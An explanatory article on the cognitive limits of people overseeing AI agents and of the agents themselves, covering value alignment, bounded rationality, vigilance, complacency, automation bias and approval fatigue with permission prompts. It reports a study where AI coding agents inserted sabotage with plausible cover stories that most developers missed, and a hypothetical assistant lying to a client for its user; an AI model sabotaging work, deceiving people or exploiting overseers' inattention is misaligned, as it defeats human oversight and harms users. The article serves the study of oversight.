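# Cognitive limits of human overseers and AI agents in joint decisions, and what they mean for value alignment

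## Human-agent teams, joint decisions and value alignment

A human-agent team consists of one or more people and one or more AI agents whose tasks depend on each other and serve a shared goal. An AI agent is software, sometimes with a robot body, that can answer questions and also take actions such as booking a flight, editing code or moving a meeting. The person gives it instructions, approves or rejects what it proposes, corrects it and can stop it. Researchers were discussing AI as a teammate for human operators in the mid-1990s. Agents built on large language models have since brought such teams into ordinary offices and homes.

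In a joint decision, the person and the AI agent both have limited time, information, memory and computation. Economists and psychologists call decision-making under such limits bounded rationality. The person has other things to do, cannot see everything the agent has processed, and often does not know what they want until they face a choice. The agent works from a partial record of the situation and from guesses about the person. These limits matter for value alignment, the continuing process of getting an agent to act on the values of the people it serves. The agent learns those values mostly from people's statements, choices and corrections, and the same people have to notice when it has learned wrongly.

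### Who decides, and in what role

Humans and AI agents form a team when they depend on each other. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of AI in US military operations, gives the example of an infantry soldier, who may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map without forming a team with them. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) repeats a stricter test from an earlier review by O'Neill and colleagues, in which the agent must also have considerable freedom to decide for itself and its human teammates must regard it as an independent entity. An assistant that reschedules meetings on its own initiative probably passes this test, but a spelling checker does not.

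A joint decision is a choice whose outcome depends on both what the agent proposes or does and how the person responds. Silence counts as a response. For example, if an assistant announces that it will move a meeting at noon unless the person objects, the meeting moves even if the person never opens the message.

An overseer monitors an agent and can approve, correct or stop what it does. The National Academies committee cites work for NATO by Boardman and Butcher, who listed five things a person needs for meaningful control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to engage with it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. A stop button gives a person a choice and a way to affect the system, but not time, understanding or the ability to predict, which depend on the person's workload and knowledge.

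*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) lists several roles a person can have in relation to an agent: supervisor, operator, peer and bystander. A supervisor sets the goals, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. An operator directs the agent's actions more closely, as a drone pilot does. A peer splits the work with the agent. A bystander has no say but is affected by the results, like a colleague whose meeting an assistant has just moved. The role helps determine what the person is responsible for and what they can see. One person may have several roles in a morning, and a peer may have to become the agent's supervisor at short notice, with only a partial view of what it has been doing.

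### Instructions, intentions, preferences and values

Mirsky and colleagues describe a personal assistant with access to someone's calendar and email that has to organise a busy week. Suppose the user, a parent with a full-time job, types "clear my Thursday afternoon".

The instruction is those four words. The parent's intention in writing them is to be at a daughter's school concert at three. Preferences rank the ways of getting there. The parent would rather move the weekly team call than the client meeting, and would rather work late on Wednesday than start at seven on Friday. Values are more general. They include being present for one's children and dealing honestly with colleagues, and they apply just as much in weeks without a concert.

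An agent can get one of these right and another wrong. If it deletes everything after noon, including the concert, it has followed the instruction but not the intention. If it keeps the concert but schedules the client for seven on Friday, it has followed the intention but gone against the parent's preferences. If it finds a slot that suits everyone by telling the client that the parent is ill, the calendar looks perfect, and the parent may never learn that the agent lied on their behalf.

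In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) found that papers on the subject use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and they propose distinguishing them. In their account, values are the most abstract, goals are values applied to a particular context, and preferences are priorities among options, based on both values and goals. An intention, in these terms, is the goal someone has in mind when giving an instruction. They add that nobody can reliably infer a person's values from their goal. The parent may want to attend the concert out of affection or because of a promise to the other parent, and the reason matters when the school offers a video link.

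### Teammate or tool

Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about whether an agent that does this kind of work should be called a "teammate", and *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in a cognitive engineering journal, shows that the question is still open. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long argued against the word. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls a public debate in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes was promoting software agents that take the initiative because they know the user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control.

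In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) gave the fullest early account of what a machine teammate would have to do. They began with four requirements that, in their view, people meet when they act jointly. People enter a "Basic Compact", a mostly tacit agreement to work together, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. They can predict one another, and they can redirect one another as conditions change. They also maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. All of this takes continual effort. During an army exercise that Klein, Woods and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander called a staff member to make sure the staff member had seen it, because the commander could not tell from the display.

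The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. An agent must enter some version of the compact, model what the other participants are trying to do, be predictable, accept redirection, show its status and intentions, interpret people's signals, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help manage attention and limit the effort that coordination takes. Several of these requirements concern the limits of the human operator. An autopilot can compensate for ice on a wing without the crew noticing, until it nears the limit of what it can correct and an unprepared crew has to take over. Alarms with fixed thresholds do not solve the problem, because they tend to go off too early or too late. The requirements can also conflict, since an agent that adapts to its user may become harder for that user to predict.

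Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the compacts that people make. At best, an agent might one day take part as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing nuance. Language models have weakened their judgement about language, but the rest of it has held up better. Some two decades later, Mirsky and colleagues still warn that fluent interaction does not establish shared understanding, and that a model can produce a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping it consistent or revising it when new evidence arrives.

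Shneiderman thinks trying to build AI teammates is a mistake. In a book excerpt titled *Hitting the Books*, he writes that human teammates are "very different from computers" and asks whether the promise of a perfect teammate will leave users "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He would rather build "supertools" and "tele-bots", powerful devices under human control. In SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, he says the teammate metaphor encourages designers to copy human abilities when they could be using what computers do distinctively well. He is also concerned about blame, and wrote in a set of lecture slides, "Only humans are liable, legally and morally".

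The National Academies committee accepted that current systems fell well short of good teammates but still defended the word "team". Its members argued that the criteria for a good teammate give designers a goal, and that coordination becomes more necessary as the technology becomes more capable. They pointed out that soldiers have long worked with birds and other animals. They also denied that "team" implies equality, because team members can differ in capability, responsibility and authority. Most of the field seems to agree with the committee. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the arguments, cites Shneiderman himself as observing that the tool view is not the majority view.

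Whether an agent is called a "teammate" or a "tool" matters less than the length of the dispute suggests. Both camps keep the person in charge, on the grounds that people carry the legal and moral responsibility, and both want agents whose behaviour people can see and change. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, made observability and directability the two basic properties of a machine team player, and Shneiderman asks for much the same in a tool. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and prefer the word "sidekick".

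The metaphor does affect who does the work of coordination, though. A person using a tool has to notice problems themselves, including their own tiredness. An agent built as a teammate has to share that work by tracking what the person has seen, warning them as it nears its limits and raising conflicts between goals. To do this, it needs a model of the person, which can be wrong. The teammate framing may also change what the person expects. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) sets out Shneiderman's case, which links this framing to unclear responsibility and to automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of other available evidence.

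There is little direct evidence on the effects of calling an AI a teammate. *What's in a Name?* (2026) surveyed 751 US employees who used AI at least weekly and found that those who saw it as a teammate accepted it more readily. In two further experiments with written scenarios, calling the AI a teammate led participants to attribute more of a mind to it, which tended to go with greater acceptance. When the analysis controlled for that effect, however, the label itself was associated with lower scores on some measures, such as trust and perceived usefulness. These measures don't show whether the label makes people check an agent's work less carefully.

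### Value alignment as a process

A well-coordinated team can still pursue something its human members would reject on reflection. Research on value alignment addresses this possibility, but researchers define value alignment in many ways. Some mean making the agent's objective function, the score it tries to maximise, match the person's. This approach draws heavily on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what someone wants from how they behave. Others state only a broad aim, and some give no definition.

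McKinlay and colleagues reviewed this literature to find a common core. They found 734 papers in the Scopus database and had 172 after screening these and following up bibliographies. A single coder labelled the abstracts, introductions and conclusions passage by passage, then did the same for the full text of 85 papers. They define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents, who have to express abstract values and put them into practice in varied settings while "managing the cognitive limits of both humans and AI agents" and balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. By this definition, aligning a system once, before release, is not enough.

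They divide the process into two stages. In the first, *identification and operationalisation*, people make their values known, and the agent and its developers turn those values into something that can guide decisions. This includes reconciling the values of several people and interpreting a value in a given context. The stage combines identification with operationalisation because trying to act on a value often reveals that nobody had specified it well enough. For example, "being there for the family" is too vague to help the assistant weigh the concert against a grandparent's hospital appointment.

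At this stage, people mainly struggle to express what they value. They are poor at stating their preferences explicitly or in numbers, cannot compare enough scenarios in their heads to cover what might happen, and have trouble describing their values without concrete examples. The agent may be unable to infer those values from behaviour alone, and its model of the world may lack the features that people care about. Developers cannot program the agent for every context in advance because there are too many. Asking people for their reasons helps, up to a point. In a study by Siebert and colleagues that the review discusses, an agent estimated users' value rankings better when it combined their stated motivations with their choices, but the gain over the motivations alone was small. McKinlay and colleagues suggest that the values behind people's choices may differ from the ones they report when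 asked to justify those choices.

The second stage, *calibration*, consists of evaluation, feedback and adjustment. People need it because values, or at least how they apply, keep changing, so a system that suits its users at launch can become misaligned even if nobody changes it. Context can change between one decision and the next. A care robot, for example, may need to behave differently with a patient than with a nurse, and to switch in the time it takes to move between rooms. Over a longer period, someone who used social media for entertainment may decide to protect their mental health, while the recommender system keeps suggesting entertainment. Over generations, whole societies change their minds, as they did about duelling.

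During calibration, the person has to notice a problem, report it, and understand how the agent interpreted the correction. This takes attention, and people make mistakes when teaching agents. It is still unclear how often people should reassess a system, partly because each assessment takes effort from the user. McKinlay and colleagues also warn that contact with agents may change people's values, including the ones they are using to judge the agents.

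The agent has difficulty identifying what a correction refers to. Mirsky and colleagues note that feedback can concern a particular action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference or the boundaries of acceptable help. If the parent moves the client meeting off Friday at seven, that could mean "this client hates early starts", "never book me before nine" or "ask before you touch client meetings". The agent may also be unable to represent the lesson the parent intended. Everyone may have to return to the first stage if, for instance, a correction shows that the developers overlooked a group of people or misread a value.

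The value alignment literature contains little evidence of how large these limits are in practice. McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers had neglected calibration, and that most evaluations relied on simulations or theoretical proofs, usually in scenarios researchers had devised for their own methods. They cite five studies with human participants that concentrate on modelling what users value, which is part of identification. Only two studies had people examine or interact with a system in a way relevant to whether it was aligned, and one of those, on human-robot teams, was really about trust.

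Some of this scarcity may reflect where they looked. They searched English-language computer science papers up to November 2023, before agents built on language models came into wide use. They think later work on language models fits their themes, but they did not code it. Experiments with people also exist outside the value alignment literature. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) searched the literature on human-computer interaction and found 133 empirical studies, published between 2007 and 2024, in which people worked directly with fairly autonomous agents. They included only studies in which the person and agent worked towards a shared goal. Such experiments can show how well people coordinate with an agent, but they seldom show whether the agent has learned the right goal.

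## What bounded rationality means

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957 for an idea he had published two years earlier. Economists at the time assumed an "economic man" who knew his options and their consequences, had stable preferences among them and could calculate which was best. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) said there was no evidence that people facing complex choices made such calculations, or could make them. Simon wanted a theory suited to the information and computing power that people actually have.

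In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. Simon called this way of choosing *satisficing* and the threshold the seller's *aspiration level*. He argued that treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory can be reasonable, because the seller may not have both offers in hand and may have to accept or refuse each one before the next arrives. Satisficing also reduces the research needed, because someone who has found an option that is sure to be good enough has no reason to investigate the rest.

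Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10^24 legal ways. By looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions he tried. This works only if chess has enough positions that a player can recognise as won.

In 1956 Simon followed with a paper on the environment. Together, the two papers argue that a good strategy has to fit both the mind's limits and the structure of the environment where the person uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of birds that eat insects. When many insects are on the plants and few are in flight, a bird that picks them off leaves does better than one that hunts in the air. Similarly, a parent who moves a meeting to the first free slot will do well in a quiet week, when most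 slots are about equally good, and badly in a week when only one suits everybody.

### Making the best of limits

Later researchers asked how well a mind or machine with given limits could possibly do. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose explaining human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives a formula for this idea, which goes by the name of resource rationality. The score of a heuristic, or mental shortcut, is

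expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and resources used

and a person should use the heuristic with the highest score among those their brain can carry out. Suppose a quick look at the calendar finds a slot worth 8 and costs 1 in effort, while writing to everyone finds a slot worth 10 and costs 5. The quick look wins, by 7 to 5. If the meeting matters ten times as much, so that the slots are worth 80 and 100, writing to everyone wins by 95 to 79.

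Attention is one of the resources people have to ration. Lieder and Griffiths count the economist Christopher Sims's 2003 theory of rational inattention among the mathematical models of bounded rationality. In this theory, even freely available information takes attention to absorb. People therefore choose what to look at and how closely, and stop when a better decision would not be worth the extra attention. A parent with sixty unread messages might read the client's in full, skim the school's and ignore the rest. That can be the best available policy even if it misses an important message.

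The corresponding idea for machines is bounded optimality. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that no real agent can take the best action at every instant, because working it out takes time. Finding it eventually is not much use either, since a chess program might choose the right move but take 10^50 times too long. Working out how long to think is another problem, and often a harder one. Russell and Subramanian therefore judge whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better in the same environment. Lieder and Griffiths note that it is always possible to meet this standard.

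Simon, by contrast, wanted to know how people actually search and when they stop. A person can satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough, without optimising anything, including the time and effort spent searching.

### The noisy-choice model

Researchers who want AI systems to learn people's values from their behaviour usually use a simpler model of human choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability that a person chooses option a is proportional to exp(β·U(a)), where U(a) is the option's expected utility to that person. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

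When a person chooses between two options with utilities 3 and 2, the probability of choosing the better one is exp(3β) / (exp(3β) + exp(2β)), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, so the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3, and approaches 100% as β grows.

The chance of choosing each option depends only on the difference between the utilities, so errors become rarer as more is at stake. The value of β can be interpreted only together with the scale of the utilities. For example, options worth 30 and 20 at β = 0.1 give the same 73%. Some predictions are odd. If the parent at β = 1 gets a third option, also worth 2, the chance of choosing the best one falls from 73% to 58%, even if the two worse options are the same meeting at 2:00 and 2:05.

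The larger problem is that people's errors are often not random. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) repeats two questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people in the 1970s. In one, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people took the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second. If utility depends on the money a person ends up with, no value of β can produce this result, because the model gives the same probabilities for both questions.

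People also tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. Tversky and Kahneman first estimated the ratio at 2.25, and a 2024 meta-analysis cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found an average of 1.97.

False beliefs and forgetting also cause systematic errors rather than random ones. A parent who wrongly believes that a client is in London will keep proposing times that suit London, and a parent who has forgotten the concert will choose a time without considering it. Random slips tend to cancel out over many choices, but these errors repeat until somebody corrects the belief or reminds the parent. This makes them a particular problem for an agent trying to infer what the parent values.

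### Ignorance, weakness of will, bias and unsettled values

A person is ignorant when they lack evidence, and boundedly rational when they cannot make full use of the evidence they have. Russell and Subramanian note that even a perfectly rational agent can be ignorant, because it maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. The gambler does not know the digit but is limited by computation rather than evidence, since anyone can compute the digit from what they already know about π. Savage added that computing it would be wasteful if it cost more than the prize. An unread email is harder to classify, because the recipient has the evidence in one sense and lacks it in another. It seems fair to speak of bounded attention if the recipient chose to skip the message, and of ignorance if they had no way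 of knowing it was there.

More time to think can help when bounded rationality keeps someone from working out what is best, but weakness of will means acting against what one already thinks is best. Suppose a parent promised to stop work at six and is still answering email at eight. If they forgot the promise, the cause was limited memory, and a reminder should fix it. If they remember it and still think they should stop, but carry on anyway, they are showing weakness of will. An observer could easily confuse either case with a third, in which the parent has changed their mind about what matters this evening.

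Bias is a pattern of error in one direction, and limited resources are only one possible cause. Lieder and Griffiths mention another, which is that a strategy that works in ordinary life can produce errors in a laboratory task that differs from it. Limited resources may explain even anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to whatever number came first, though it looks like a plain defect. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* models people as starting from that number and adjusting away from it. Each adjustment takes time, so a person who uses time well will stop before the estimate is fully corrected. The model accounted for ten findings about anchoring, which suggests that at least some biases are by-products of bounded rationality.

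A person with unsettled values may have all the time and information they need and still find neither option better. Economists usually assume that people can rank any two options, but Simon's 1955 paper allowed for goals that people cannot put on a single scale. Suppose the parent cannot choose between the concert and taking a grandparent to hospital. If an hour of quiet thought would settle the matter, the parent only lacked time. If it would not, the parent may rate the two equally, in which case a small bonus, such as free parking at the hospital, should decide it. If the bonus changes nothing, the parent probably has no ranking to discover. The noisy-choice model cannot represent a missing ranking, because a modeller who sees the parent choose each option half the time has to give the options equal utilities or set β to zero.

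### When to call a choice a mistake

If anchoring can result from a sensible use of time, many other apparent biases may also come from using limited resources sensibly. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) uses this idea to explain why people look error-prone to psychologists and remarkably efficient to computer scientists. Limited resources force people to rely on shortcuts that sometimes fail, but have also forced them to become good at using what they have. According to research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, even forgetting can help, because it keeps the memories a person is most likely to need easy to recall. Simple rules can also be more accurate than elaborate ones. With little data, giving every clue equal weight often predicts better than trying to calculate the ideal weights, because the calculated weights tend to fit accidents in the sample.

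This argument can make almost any choice look efficient if a researcher sees the behaviour first and then chooses how much time and effort to assume that thinking takes. In their reply to critics, Lieder and Griffiths describe resource-rational analysis as an advance in method, which is a weaker claim than saying that people make the best use of their minds. Someone who claims that a particular bias is efficient still has to show that the time and effort it saves outweigh the harm from the errors it causes.

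The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes two ways philosophers can respond to human limits. They can change the standard of rationality to fit those limits, or keep the standard and accept that people fall short of it. Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* calls a choice substantively rational if it serves the person's goals, and procedurally rational if the person reached it by a reasonable method. This distinction allows for both responses.

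Suppose the parent approves the assistant's plan for the week after a three-second glance and misses a clash with the concert. By the parent's own goals, the approval was a mistake. But if the last two hundred plans were fine and a full check takes ten minutes, glancing may have been a reasonable policy. The assistant would be wrong to conclude that the parent cares little about the concert. Putting the clash at the top of the plan would probably help more than telling the parent to check everything.

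### AI agents have limits too

An early research proposal on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had four aims. One was to understand what the computational limitations of both people and machines mean for value alignment.

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its context, so a scheduling agent may work from this month's messages without last year's. Extra computation costs money and delays the answer. The agent also has access only to what its software connects it to, so it cannot know about a promise the parent made at breakfast. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) applies resource rationality to these constraints. It proposes that an agent approximate the agreement that everyone affected would reach, choosing its method by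 weighing the expected mutual benefit against the resources each method requires. The agent might apply a stored rule to a routine clash, but simulate a negotiation or consult the people involved when the case is unusual.

It is hard to predict an agent's errors from these constraints. Bini and colleagues asked language models from four companies sixteen classic psychology questions. On questions about preferences, such as the pair about gains and losses, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six, and the older Claude 2 to one. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, newer and larger models answered more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. All these models are now several generations old.

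More deliberation does not reliably help. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven newer models on 30 management decisions, each with and without an irrelevant feature such as an arbitrary number. Models that reasoned before answering were no less affected than comparable models that did not. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring (being pulled toward an arbitrary number) ran in the same direction as in humans. Four of the others leaned the opposite way in every model, but with five test items per bias, only the reversal for framing (describing the same choice as a gain or a loss) was statistically reliable. Asking the models to restate the numbers first reduced anchoring on all five items, but this could be due to chance.

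Kraishan's test covers only fairly short deliberation. GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620. Another 2026 comparison, of 20 models making risky choices, conflicts with Kraishan's result. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports that framing influenced the conversational models in that comparison but not the reasoning models. The different tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In any case, a person who knows how a human colleague tends to err cannot safely apply the same correction to an agent's advice, because the agent may err in the opposite direction.

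## Limits on an overseer's attention

An overseer has to notice an agent's error before correcting it. Researchers have named four of the ways people can miss errors, and all four could happen to the parent in a single busy week.

*Vigilance decrement* means detecting fewer rare signals as a monitoring task goes on, as when the parent watches the assistant's activity log for two hours and catches fewer slips as time passes. *Complacency* means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. A parent who stops opening the weekly plan after months without a mistake may be complacent. *Automation bias* means trusting an automated system despite evidence against it, as when the assistant reports no clashes and the parent believes it despite the concert invitation on the fridge. *Approval fatigue* means scrutinizing actions less when many need approval in a row. By the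 fortieth request to move a meeting, the parent may be tapping "yes" without reading.

These problems can occur together, but they don't all have the same remedy. A break should help an overseer who has been watching for too long, but probably not one who has stopped checking because the assistant has a good record.

### Watching for rare signals

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, the Clock Test, and published the results in 1948. In the test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for one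 hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

Detection fell by roughly ten percentage points after the first half-hour and stayed low for the rest of the session. The break restored it completely. Mackworth also had some participants wait for telephone instructions while they watched. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but it improved sharply after the only message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to expect more signals at that point, but the warning had no effect.

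Psychologists still disagree about the cause. According to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, the predominant theory is that monitoring is hard mental work and gradually uses up a limited supply of attention. A rival theory is that people's minds wander. The effect of the telephone message is hard to explain with the first theory, because encouragement should not restore attention that has been used up.

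Signal detection theory separates a watcher's *sensitivity*, or how well they can tell a skip from an ordinary step, from their *criterion*, or how much evidence they want before reporting one. Both affect how many skips they catch. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, discuss an argument that much of the decline comes from a stricter criterion and not from lost sensitivity. One study they cite found that both changed and that lapses of attention increased. Later studies using the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses.

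An overseer who has learned that signals are rare has good reason to want more evidence before raising an alarm. A stricter criterion can therefore be sensible, but a lapse in attention is harder to defend.

People overseeing an AI agent usually have their own work to do and look at the agent now and then. Few watch it continuously, as Mackworth's participants watched the clock, so the next two problems are more relevant to most overseers.

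### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave the first experimental evidence of complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty people in two experiments used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine and dealt with malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the system missed, and it did miss some.

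For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. Participants with the constant system caught only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the alternating system caught about four-fifths. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants only had to monitor the engine, and they caught the missed malfunctions efficiently with either system.

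So the participants could see the failures. Those with steady automation seem to have given their attention to the steering and the fuel instead. People who use AI agents are in a similar position, because they usually delegate a task so they can do something else.

Automation bias differs from complacency in that it concerns what evidence a person acts on rather than how much they check. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 students in a simulated cockpit. Half had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and told them when to act. The researchers told these students that the aid was good but imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

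An *error of omission* is a failure to respond to a problem because the machine gave no alert. Students without the aid missed about 3% of the events used to test for this, while students with the aid, which gave no alert for those events, missed about 41%. An *error of commission* is following a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. Students followed the aid's recommendation about 65% of the time when the gauges showed it was wrong.

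An error of omission can be hard to distinguish from complacency, since in both cases the person may not have looked. Errors of commission are easier to distinguish because the person makes the mistake by following the advice, sometimes despite having seen evidence against it.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which more than 100 software developers worked with AI coding agents that inserted sabotage into the code, and 94% of the developers failed to detect it. Even when a separate monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. Minimal review of the code accounted for 67% of failures, plausible cover stories for 22%, and trust built up through routine use for 11%.

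### Approving many actions in a row

Many agents ask for permission before doing anything that might cause harm. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

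Each request interrupts the person's work. Nearly all requests are harmless, and approving one lets the work continue while refusing one holds it up, so people can easily form a habit of approving. Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful as they got used to their agents. They clicked past prompts they recognised, and when time was short they sometimes did not review an action at all. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a model, not tested on people, which assumes that every request tires the reviewer. In this model, a system that asks about more actions can end up less safe.

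Tiredness is only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for even a fresh and careful reviewer to judge the risk. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

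The largest experiment on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

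Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected their command. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This difference fits approval fatigue, but most of the failure was present from the start, when about 83% of testers approved the command. They may have been in the habit of approving prompts in their ordinary work. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved in a test environment could do much damage. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful than usual.

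Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment in the article announcing that the automated check would become the default on several of its plans. The article does not give the share of harmless commands that the testers or the check blocked, and a reviewer can catch every dangerous command by rejecting everything. Anthropic also conceded in its earlier article that the check is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. Still, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these points to explain easily.

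A smaller experiment found better but still weak scrutiny. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of those seven. Long-term fatigue can hardly explain such a high rate after so few prompts. Another group set rules in advance and saw only about 11 prompts, yet let through about 60%, so fewer prompts alone did not make people more careful.

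Several differences might explain why Yan's participants did better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions they saw were out of bounds, while Anthropic's testers saw one such command in a whole coding session, and their prompts described each action in ordinary language. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes, because a participant might have welcomed an action they had not requested.

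### When little checking is reasonable

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many people are clicking through reflexively, but a high approval rate is very weak evidence of that unless we also know how many requests should have been refused. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they can be demanding when a decision seems worth their time. A plan describes the work in terms they understand, and a bad one could waste an hour. Plans may also be wrong more often than individual commands, which would make the difference weaker evidence about attention.

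Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in a 2000 paper on attention and complacency that an operator with several displays to watch should look less often at the most reliable one, and will therefore miss some of its failures. In their view, an operator is complacent only if they look less often than an ideal observer would in the same position. The 1993 flight simulator experiment measured how many failures participants caught, not how often they looked, so it cannot show whether they were complacent in this sense.

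Checking can take a surprising amount of time when errors are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, reading a request properly takes ten seconds, and careful reading catches half of the dangerous ones. On average, a person would have to read 20,000 requests to prevent one incident, which would take almost 56 hours. That time would be well worth spending to save a company's customer database, but not a scratch file. As in the theory of rational inattention, the sensible policy is to read some requests closely and skim others, provided the overseer can tell them apart at a glance.

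Anthropic's usage data suggest that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Yet Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

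That interpretation is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users have stopped paying attention. But interruptions reveal only problems that users noticed. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt, and people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the product. The figures do not show what share of serious errors either group caught.

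Better evidence would show whether people check more carefully when an error would do more harm. A researcher could plant errors of different severity, from deleting an easily restored file to deleting a database, and record how long people spend on each prompt and what they decide. People who ration their attention sensibly should take longer over the database, while those approving out of habit will approve both at the same speed. The researcher would also need to count how often people reject harmless requests, to distinguish careful reviewers from those who occasionally refuse at random.

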